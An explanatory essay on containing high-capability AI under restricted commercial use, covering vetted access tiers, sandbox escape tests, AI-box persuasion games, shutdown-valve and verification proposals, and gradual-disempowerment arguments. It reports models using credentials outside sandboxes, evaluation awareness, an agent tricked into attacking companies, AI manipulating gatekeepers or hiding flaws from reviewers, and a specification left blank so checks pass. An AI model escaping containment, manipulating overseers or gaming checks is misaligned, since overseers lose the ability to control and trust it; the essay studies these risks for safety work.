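# Containment of High-Capability AI Systems in Restricted Commercial Use

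## What restricted commercial use of a high-capability AI system involves

Some AI companies sell access to models they consider too dangerous for unrestricted release. They serve only customers they have vetted, or they keep the model in an isolated computing environment and sell its output. Both are forms of restricted deployment, meaning real use of an AI system under limits on who may use it, what it may do, or what it may access. It is uncertain whether such limits hold over months and years of daily use, and how much harm can build up while they hold.

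A current case is Claude Mythos 5.2, which the American company Anthropic put on sale on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. Both cost $8 per million tokens (short chunks of text) that a customer sends in and $40 per million that the model writes, but they have different safeguards. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Fable, which are separate models that inspect requests, outputs or internal activity and block or flag those that look dangerous. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points), writing code that exploits a software flaw, and most biology research. An older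 Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Organisations that want Mythos, which has looser safeguards, have to apply and pass a check.

Anthropic is holding back one configuration of a model that the public can already use. Anyone who got past Fable's classifiers would, for most purposes, be using Mythos.

### Who may use it, what it will do, what it can reach

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the idea behind such products before they existed. Under structured access, a developer offers controlled, arm's length use of a model without handing over the software. The paper divides the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and with which capabilities. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from retraining or copying the model to remove the use controls.

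Shevlane argues for keeping the software back because a model is closer to a set of instructions than to a collection of facts. A developer can release some facts and withhold others, but no partial release of a model teaches users enough for the good applications and too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but a user who found a substitute online had full use of it. Developers also cannot recall published software, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch how people use it and withdraw a capability later. Shevlane's early commercial case was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers used through the company's servers.

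GPT-3 returned text, and a person decided what to do with it. Newer systems also run programs and work on live machines, so the label "use controls" now covers at least three kinds of restriction that need separate names.

Vetted access restricts who may use a system. Only customers whom the developer or a government has checked and approved may use the model or its riskier abilities. Classifiers and refusal training restrict what the system will do. Containment restricts what the system can reach or affect, whatever it is trying to do. The usual tool for containment is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a program runs with limited access to files, networks and other machines.

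Restricting a model's use can be very different from containing the model, as the terms on which Anthropic sells its two products show. People often assume that a restricted model is also contained.

| Product | Who may use it | What it will do | Where customers may point it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Anyone | General work; classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity and most biology research | Whatever the user connects |
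| Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a code-scanning service | Claude Enterprise customers, vetted or not | Scan code for flaws, watch it for changes, track fixes | The customer's own code |
| Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Verified organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Systems the customer owns or maintains |
| Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Verified organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks and the tools for them | Systems the customer has permission to test |
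| Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government, up to 25 users each | The widest range, short of a list of bans | Power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers |

Each of the last three rows has stricter rules than the one before on who may use the model, looser rules on what it will do, and more dangerous targets. The last column also lists permissions, which are weaker than technical barriers. A vetted customer can point the model at code that a business currently runs on, and the customer largely decides which network the model works from. In its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks Red Team and Specialized customers to attest that they have "outbound network controls", meaning rules on what traffic may leave their systems. The controls required for Defense Access cover only logins and access keys. An attestation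 may well be true, but it relies on the customer's word, whereas a developer can inspect a sandbox it built itself.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported the company's results for Claude Opus 5.5, another model in the programme, at different access tiers. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges, all of which required a cyber operation of several stages. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34 (68 per cent). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) put the same model's success rate without safeguards at 67.6 per cent. The set of challenges was small, and the developer ran the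 trials itself. Some actions, such as deploying ransomware, remain blocked for Red Team customers, but for the kind of work tested there was almost no restriction left on what the model would do, and safety depended on choosing the right customers.

### From a sealed question-answerer to general release

Deployments can be placed on a scale from closed to open. A system that can only answer questions, which the older literature calls an oracle, is near the closed end. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used it as an example of confinement, their word for restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software. They treated confinement as one type of containment, which they defined as keeping a superintelligent AI from gaining the means of world domination. A commercial operator needs a definition that also counts much smaller harms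 as failures, such as a break-in at one hospital.

A permitted channel is any route by which operators intend a contained system to affect the world, such as its answers, code or designs. Even an oracle has one. Barrett and Baum also mention an AI with no connection to the world, for safety testing. That might be the safest arrangement, although they point out that confinement does not necessarily increase safety. Without a permitted channel, however, the operators have no output to sell.

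The next arrangement is an agent in a sandbox. The agent carries out a task over many steps, running programs and acting on the results, and the operator can examine the finished work before it leaves the sandbox. The vetted-customer service, which is how Mythos is offered, comes after that. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme in which higher levels of verification unlock more powerful capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. General release, as with Fable, is further along the scale. Publication of the model's files is at the far end, and none of Shevlane's controls can be relied on after that.

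Each step along the scale adds people and connections, but not necessarily danger at the same rate. A sealed system whose advice a government follows could do more damage than a public chatbot that drafts e-mails. Some products also fit two places on the scale. Anthropic lets approved security firms offer a "managed service" in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. To the client this looks like an oracle with a human editor, even though the model may be working directly on the client's systems.

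### Escape and slow harm

An escape occurs when a system reaches machines, data or people outside its assigned environment without authorisation. Help Net Security described trials of Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic tested its models for escapes across more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of the tasks only by getting out of the sandbox. Mythos 5, from June, used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

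Those numbers measure how readily a model escapes through a gap left in its containment, and they provide little evidence of whether it could break out of a secured system. They are also harder to interpret because the 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Researchers call this tendency evaluation awareness, and Anthropic concedes that it makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict. However the rate is interpreted, each escape is a definite event with a time and place that a log can record.

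Slow harm is damage that builds up from many permitted uses, none of which looks serious alone. The Mythos programme is a mild example that is still developing. Between April and July 2026, organisations with early access used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software flaws, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code added about 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total are rated critical or high in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far.

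All of those scans were permitted uses, and most were probably good for the organisations that ran them. Together they have revealed a large number of flaws that still need to be patched. The gap between the two figures is only a rough guide, because the 33 organisations that supplied the data sorted and reported their findings in different ways. The flaws existed before the scans, but more people now know where they are, and a known flaw causes damage when an attacker exploits it before it is patched. When Anthropic (2026) launched a further programme to help defenders in October, the company wrote that finding flaws is easier than ever and that it had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

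No barrier failed in that story, so no alarm would have gone off. Trajectory monitoring, which judges an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone, can catch a plan that unfolds over hours. It is much less obvious how it would catch a backlog that has spread across dozens of companies when the sequences at each company look fine.

### Misuse and misalignment

Problems can also be classified by whether they start with misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a customer turns the system to a harmful end. In August 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), hackers convinced the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was a simulation and used it to attack seven companies. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A model that picks up credentials from outside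 its sandbox to finish a job, when its operators meant it to stay inside, may be an example.

Vetting customers protects against misuse but not misalignment, since even the most trustworthy customer receives the same model as everybody else. Containment should in principle protect against both, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Some cases are mixed. The Cursor agent did what its users asked because it was given a false account of what they were asking for, which could be called either misuse or poor judgement by the system.

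Slow harm requires neither. An honest customer and a well-behaved model are enough, provided there is sufficient volume.

### Why commerce matters

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a way for developers to control their most cyber-capable models "while still commercializing them". Control and commercialization are compatible up to a point, but a developer that sells tokens earns more when customers use the model more, and more use puts pressure on each of the restrictions above.

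Restricted commercial use first requires vetting on a larger scale. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but warns applicants that Red Team reviews currently take longer because of high demand. A few people could carefully vet the roughly 40 organisations that had Mythos in April, but with more applicants, a queue forms.

The model also becomes connected to more systems when customers use it to serve their own clients. Besides managed services, Anthropic accepts applications for products built on Defense Access, as long as the end user cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet allow products that let outsiders prompt the model. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported similar new programmes at OpenAI, through which vetted security companies use its models to secure their clients'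 environments. In these arrangements the developer has checked the security company, but it is up to that company whether anyone checks the clients' systems.

Permitted use can also produce more output than people can check. At Mythos's list price, ignoring the cost of input, $1,000 buys 25 million output tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that is nearly 19 million English words, or about seven months of full-time reading for one person, and nobody is going to read it all. In one demonstration, an Anthropic engineer had more than 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 write, test and review code around the clock for eight days, and they produced a working prototype of an operating system. Customers adapt to this volume. In TechRadar's *It feels like working with another staff-level engineer*, an engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify says that after a few exchanges he can tell the model to go ahead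 and "trust that it’ll complete it with little intervention". That may be sensible for a single task, but it is also how unchecked output builds up through a permitted channel.

Commercial interests sometimes work against containment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring. Yet the same page lets eligible customers who already had an exemption keep it until a replacement system is ready. Blocking requests can also lose a company money, since a customer whose legitimate request is blocked may go elsewhere. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor. It says the safeguards are as robust as before, which may be right, but this is the seller's own claim.

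At this point, engineers in other hazardous industries would ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case is hard to keep current because a successful product keeps gaining new uses and settings. An argument that was sound for 40 organisations scanning their own code has to be made again for the clients of their clients.

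## Arguments and proofs about whether a useful system can be contained

A safety case for a contained AI product needs some reason to think that a system can be both contained and useful. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, but mostly about an imagined superintelligence and mostly without data, so their work is little help in estimating how often real barriers fail. It is more useful for working out which guarantees an operator could have in principle, and how much less useful each would make the system.

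### From confined programs to boxed AI

Butler Lampson described the confinement problem in a 1973 note. Someone runs an untrusted program on private data and wants to be sure that it will not pass the data on. Anything an outsider can observe about a running program can carry a message, so blocking its official output is not enough. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of a machine that spells out a secret through its left and right steps along its memory tape, while its official output stays harmless.

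Lampson was thinking of ordinary software. An AI might look for leaks itself or try to persuade its guard to release it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, tested the second possibility by role play. He played an AI that could only send text messages, and another person played the gatekeeper with the power to release it. According to Fox, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper in three of five games, and a second experimenter, Corwin, got similar results on a larger scale.

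Five games are too few to estimate how often a gatekeeper would give in, and Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers who lost. The games are still good evidence that a channel can be dangerous even if it carries only text. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, objects that the gatekeepers knew from the start that the "AI" wanted to get out, and that a real operator could treat such a wish as a reason to switch it off. He also would not let any one person decide to open the box. These rules are sensible for a laboratory, but in commercial use there may be no gatekeeper to persuade, because the customer has already connected the model to live code and machines.

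In 2012, the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treated containment as a cybersecurity problem. They searched a public database of software vulnerabilities and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They proposed combining several dissimilar barriers so that a bug in one would not open the whole container. They also worried that researchers might disable something essential if the container got in the way of their work. Physично disconnecting the system from the internet was not enough, in their view, because it does not stop an AI from tampering with its monitors or its own test results.

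Babcock and colleagues proposed containment as a temporary way to test an AI safely while its developers worked on more lasting properties, such as a willingness to accept correction. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, likewise reports general agreement that limits on a superintelligence's capabilities are temporary at best. A company that sells the output of a contained model is therefore using the container for longer, and under more pressure, than Babcock and colleagues intended in their guidelines.

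### The usefulness dilemma

An AI system is useless to its owner if none of its output can leave containment. Fox borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's point that an AI confined to a simulated world, with no information about the real one, cannot help with any real problem. A system that provides useful work can also influence people outside containment, because the work is only useful if somebody acts on it.

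An AI might escape containment even if its operators keep it completely sealed while it runs and read its work only after switching it off. The AI could have designed the work to trick its readers into restarting it outside the sandbox. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raises this objection in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

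A better reply is that influence is a matter of degree. Narrow outputs carry less of it, and people can check some outputs without trusting their source. For example, a mechanical proof checker accepts or rejects a mathematical proof by fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. Operators can also limit how much information they receive. An AI that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions gives them at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, and it would be hard to persuade a gatekeeper with so little. Babcock and colleagues describe a similar limit for their strictest level of containment, which would keep messages too simple for manipulation.

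Even a short message can have large effects. One of Turchin's examples is an AI that uses a single bit to advise generals, honestly, that a nuclear first strike is worth the risk. Another, taken from the novelist Stanisław Lem, is an AI that improves a toothpaste recipe in a way that will slowly lower human fertility, because it has worked out that a smaller population would solve an ecological problem. Testers could confirm that the toothpaste cleans teeth and never think to check its effect on fertility.

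Narrow outputs are a good answer to the dilemma only when the check covers everything that matters about the output and a wrong answer would do limited damage. Reports of software flaws meet these conditions fairly well because an engineer can often reproduce the flaw. Patches meet them less well because tests can confirm that a patch removes the old flaw but can't rule out a new one. General business advice meets them poorly. An operator could sell only work like flaw reports, but it would give up much of the market.

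### Thresholds, rationed use and a safety valve

Turchin accepts that any box will eventually fail and looks for a way to use one anyway. His model is the nuclear power plant, where engineers hold a chain reaction at a steady level rather than try to contain an unlimited one. He proposes to limit an AI's self-improvement in the same way, within four layers of defence. The innermost layer is a design that fails safely. The second limits the AI's capabilities and has circuit breakers that stop it at the first sign of a "treacherous turn", when it begins to work against its owners. The third isolates the AI from the outside world. The fourth is a set of measures to stop an AI that has already escaped, equivalent to a plant's evacuation zone and iodine tablets.

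He gives the isolation layer alone something like a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI, and places his hope in combining layers. If each of four layers fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. He also reports an objection to multiplying small probabilities in this way, which he attributes to Yudkowsky. An agent that can get past one barrier can probably get past the next, and it may find a single route round all of them. The objection seems right for any methodical attacker, and it makes the one-in-10,000 figure a best case.

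Turchin's safe operating threshold is the level at which an AI is useful but cannot break its containment from the inside. He guesses that an AI equal to about ten people working together would be safe and that one equal to more than 1,000 would not, though he describes the lower figure as intuitive. The unit is also hard to apply. More than 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 worked together for eight days in Anthropic's demonstration, and it is unclear whether they were equal to ten people or a thousand.

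His other proposal is to ration use. If people consult a powerful AI only 1,000 times, and each consultation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of avoiding any such error is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. That risk might be tolerable for a handful of enormous scientific questions, but rationing suits a commercial service very badly. At a million uses, the same error rate would lead to about 100 catastrophic errors, and the rate would have to fall to about one in ten million to restore the 90 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

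Conitzer starts from a different worry, that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. He suggests making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its fallback. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes with an off switch between them. Engineers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any AI with a capability that worries them can get out of it. If they are worried about unrestricted internet access, visiting a particular website could trigger the shutdown. If they are worried about manipulation, the AI could get out by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking. An AI too weak to leave the inner sandbox does its job, while one strong enough to be dangerous gets out and switches itself off.

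Conitzer then works out what would make this a guarantee:

1. For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is already enough to leave the inner sandbox.
2. Before building anything stronger, developers test an AI whose capabilities lie between those two levels.
3. That AI does leave at once and press the switch.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all these assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerously capable AI. Conitzer calls them strong and offers the argument mainly to make them explicit. Developers may overlook a dangerous capability, a new model may jump past the range the tests cover, and training may not produce an AI that reliably pursues shutdown.

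The last assumption, which concerns people, looks the weakest for a commercial operator because customers would be waiting for the product to come back on after it switched itself off. Conitzer worries that operators would keep strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI went back to work, which would defeat the purpose. He also considers the possibility that a society could depend on such an AI so much that the shutdown itself would cause harm. The proposal is an argument about an untested design, and he presents it as an addition to other safeguards.

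### How small risks add up

Suppose that 200 customers each run a contained model and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance, an invented figure, of a containment failure in any month. AI agents have escaped, but estimating the true rate would require counting the deployments and months without an escape as well as the escapes.

For one customer the risk is small, about 1.2 per cent over a year. For the operator, a year contains 200 × 12 = 2,400 customer-months, and the chance that all of them pass without a failure is 0.999^2400, or about 9 per cent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

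1 − 0.999^2400 ≈ 91 per cent.

To bring it down to 1 per cent, the operator would need a monthly failure rate of about one in 240,000 per customer.

This multiplication assumes that a failure at one customer doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. But customers of one developer run the same model, and many run it on similar software. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) mentions Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. Such a flaw could weaken many sandboxes at once. In the extreme case, where all 200 customers fail together or not at all, the yearly chance of any failure drops to 1.2 per cent, but a failure affects all 200. The expected number of customer failures is 2.4 a year whether they happen independently or all together.

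The calculation also assumes a constant rate. Patching known flaws lowers the rate, but stronger models may raise it by finding gaps that earlier models missed. The table shows how much changes in the rate affect the result.

| Assumption about the 200 customers | Expected failures in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.1% a month throughout | 2.4 | 91% |
| All fail together or not at all, 0.1% a month | 2.4 | 1.2% |
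| Independent, and patching halves the rate every month | 0.4 | 33% |
| Independent, and stronger models double the rate every four months | 5.6 | 99.6% |

In practice, operators face the last two at the same time, and the outcome depends on which is faster. A clean record is also somewhat less reassuring when a developer replaces its model every few months, because much of that record comes from a weaker model.

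An average failure rate can conceal large differences between customers. If ten careless customers out of 200 each had a 2 per cent chance of failure a month and the other 190 had none, the average would be 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one failure in a year would be 91 per cent, the same as if all 200 had the average rate, but finding and removing those ten would eliminate the risk. This is a good reason to vet how customers run their systems as well as who they are.

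None of the percentages measures harm. Turchin distinguishes local accidents, such as a self-driving car's crash, from an AI that takes over the world, and a containment failure could be as minor as an agent reading one file in the wrong folder. An operator that notices and repairs minor failures quickly may accept a 91 per cent chance of at least one a year, but the same chance is unacceptable for failures that nobody can reverse.

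### What the undecidability proof rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no general method can let an operator inspect a program and prove, before running it, that it will do no harm. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program and input.

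The new proof shows that a perfect harm detector would also solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that a procedure called Harm exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running the program on that input would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I for which you want to know whether T stops.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I in isolation, where T can hurt nobody. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to carry out an instruction that harms humans.
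4. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Give HaltHarm to the Harm procedure, without running it. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it never does.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

To extend this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes at least one harmful instruction. They define a superintelligence as containable if some control strategy blocks its action when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. Such a strategy needs the Harm procedure, so they conclude that no such strategy is computable. In the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), they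 call "total containment" impossible in principle.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a procedure that must handle every possible program, while an operator needs an answer for only one model in one setting. Fox makes the same point about Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends undecidability to nearly every question about what programs compute. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to answer the question for a particular program. Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can fully control advanced AI, concedes that people can completely verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

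An illustration used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since shown that particular cases can be settled despite a general impossibility result. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify them all. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 five-state programs remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the whole five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This took years of work on very small programs, so it does not suggest that a large AI model would be easy to analyse.

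The word "otherwise" in the definition of containability also matters, because it requires the controller to allow every harmless action. The theorem does not rule out a controller that may refuse when in doubt. The simplest such controller blocks everything, which makes it perfectly safe and trivial to build, but useless. Better ones allow only the actions they can prove safe, so they also block many harmless ones. The theorem can be read as a mathematical version of the usefulness dilemma. It rules out a filter that is both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive, but operators can accept one that blocks some harmless actions.

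Time limits also change the problem. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour. For a commercial operator, the difficulty is usually judging whether the advice or code a model has produced on schedule will hurt anyone. The proof assumes that harm can be recognized, because HaltHarm contains an instruction that is harmful by definition.

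Fox goes further and disputes the conclusion about containment itself. Under his definition, a contained machine must not leak dangerous information through its output or through the way it computes. Two machines can give identical answers even if one briefly writes a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it, before erasing it. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs, so it does not apply here, and Fox considers the question open. His objection seems to me narrower than it sounds, because he agrees that containment is undecidable under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, and their main proof follows directly from the halting problem without using Rice's theorem. Fox even suspects that his own version is undecidable, partly because of Yudkowsky's role plays, though these are an odd kind of evidence for a mathematical claim.

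Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and feel confident for practical purposes, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. They also think that formal verification, which proves properties of restricted kinds of program, would not work for a machine that takes the state of the world as its input. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied to the journal version that the argument does not rule out practical safety work. This is correct, and the most direct way to do such work is to verify the container around the AI rather than try to predict the AI.

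### Proving the container safe

Moon and Varshney apply containment verification to the agentic framework, the ordinary software that receives an AI's chosen action and carries it out. Their method assumes nothing about the AI's training, goals or intelligence. The proof must show that the framework obeys its safety policy whatever actions the model returns, in any order, provided each action's type is on a fixed list.

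The proof starts with a simplified model of the container and a policy for what may cross its boundary, and shows that the policy holds after every possible sequence of actions. It then shows that a detailed model of the real container starts in a matching state, and that each step it can take corresponds to a permitted step in the simplified model. The detailed model therefore also obeys the policy, however long it runs. Dafny, a programming language and proof checker, verifies each part.

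The method was applied to PocketFlow, a very small framework whose interface had four kinds of action. The policy allowed the AI to read files only inside a designated folder, use only tools on an approved list, and continue only up to a set number of steps. An AI that requests a file outside the folder is refused, whether it asked by mistake or as part of a sophisticated plan. This guarantee does not weaken as models improve, which no estimate based on past behaviour can offer. It is also compatible with the undecidability proof, because it does not require predicting what the AI will do.

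The guarantee depends on an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that the AI can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. The proof does not cover the operating system, the hardware or the software that runs the framework. A flaw below the verified layer, such as Copy Fail, could let an AI bypass it. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend keeping a conventional sandbox underneath, but such sandboxes have the history of flaws that Babcock and colleagues found in 2017. In the compounding calculation, a proof of this kind would remove one source of the monthly failure rate and leave the others.

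How much the proof guarantees also depends on how narrow the interface is. Four kinds of action are manageable, but if one of them is "run any command", the proof is still valid and guarantees almost nothing, because that action alone can produce nearly every effect. Customers who buy a model for penetration testing want something close to that. Moon and Varshney expect safety concerns to push designers towards narrow interfaces, but paying customers will often want broader ones.

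Someone also has to write the right policy. The researchers used language models to draft the formal specifications and ran three automatic checks for drafts that were empty or too easy to satisfy. In one of their two test cases, a drafting model that could see the framework's code left part of the specification blank. The corresponding safety condition then held trivially because it applied to nothing, and the draft passed all three checks. The researchers found and reported the problem, but a customer who saw only the message "verified" would have had no warning.

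Even a well-written policy covers only what can be expressed in terms of actions and system state. It can limit how many e-mails an agent sends and to whom, but it cannot ensure that they are true or prevent them from gradually persuading an employee to make a bad decision. For this reason, Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from the method's scope. A policy also does not prevent harm that results from a combination of permitted actions, because each action satisfies it. A policy can keep a running total within one container, but 200 customers have 200 containers, and a separate proof for each places no limit on the combined actions across containers.

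## How harm can accumulate through permitted use

Three accounts of AI risk describe how permitted work could cause serious harm even if containment never fails. They concern societies that have handed much of their work to AI, so the mechanisms they describe are more useful to a commercial operator than their predictions.

### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are not. A campaign can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting the results. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her is harder, because no one can quickly measure whether her victory would lead to the society he wants.

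Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects machine learning to favour measurable goals even more than institutions already do, because it is trial and error on an enormous scale. Police forces would become better at reducing reported crime and companies at increasing profit, even where the crime continued or the profit came from manipulating customers. People would notice some of this and choose better measures, which would work for a while. Eventually, he argues, choosing the measures would become too hard for human reasoning. People would then leave that job to AI too, and judge its success by another measure.

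The other half of the essay is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and such a system would score well because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. It would start by doing useful work and looking harmless. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such a system. In his story, a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack eventually sets off failures in many automated systems at once, and people cannot regain control. By then the systems have stopped behaving as intended, so only the earlier phase is an example of harm through permitted use.

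Both halves assume that developers have failed to build AI that tries to do what they intend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes published online, questions whether a slow decline of this kind could last, because it would require AI that is always somewhat misaligned but never hostile. Developers would use millions of capable AI systems to try to fix the misalignment, and those systems would probably either help or sabotage the work. Sabotage would be a different and more urgent danger. The notes concede that AI might still remain misaligned without becoming hostile. The objection is a good one against a decline that lasts decades, but it is less reassuring for anyone who sells an imperfect model now, because flaws can accumulate in the years before developers fix the misalignment.

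### Small failures that weaken a larger system

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

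Harm can start to accumulate from a local fault, such as corrupted data in one model. Other systems build on the faulty output and enlarge the error, and the effects can return to their source and start the cycle again. Each disturbance leaves society less able to absorb the next. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where years of manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have worn down trust. An AI-driven attack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate a response.

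This can end in collapse only if the systems are closely connected and damage happens faster than it is repaired. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh describes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people who organise against it. That is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh's diagram zigzags to allow for local recoveries. But she gives no estimate of how fast societies recover, and without one there is no way to tell whether damage would outpace recovery.

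A commercial operator can apply Kasirzadeh's point about connected faults without deciding whether civilisation would collapse. She allows a weaker reading in which the result is a catastrophe that humanity survives, and the point also applies on a much smaller scale. If 50 companies build on the same AI-written code, one flaw in it is a problem for all 50.

### Institutions that no longer need people

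*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people deliberately control them, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy. The larger reason, it argues, is that institutions have always depended on human work. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on taxes from their citizens and tend to be less answerable to those citizens.

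AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People with less economic power would have less influence on politics, while companies that profited from AI could use the money to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could gradually stop serving human interests even if no AI system sought power and every system carried out its instructions correctly.

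The argument requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role, and competition so strong that anyone who holds back loses out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants much of this but disputes the conclusion. It argues that people would still own the companies and machines when wages disappeared, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would also have honest AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to listen. On this view, the scenario either requires misaligned AI or ends with a small group of people holding power. The notes include a guess that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

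This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is not much comfort to people outside the small group. It also makes access to AI more important, and a restricted product limits who has access.

### Flaws in accepted work

The three accounts suggest four ways that harm could build up in a restricted commercial system. In their basic form, none of these requires misalignment, though misalignment could make each one worse.

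| Mechanism | What is enough to cause it | What misalignment could add |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws pile up in accepted work | Ordinary mistakes and imperfect checks | Flaws that the system hides from reviewers |
| Users lose skills and become dependent | People do less of the work themselves | A system that encourages reliance on itself |
| Advice steadily shapes beliefs and decisions | A slight bias that many users share | Persuasion towards ends the users did not choose |
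| Advantage collects among those with access | A useful system that only some may use | Power that passes from those customers to the system |

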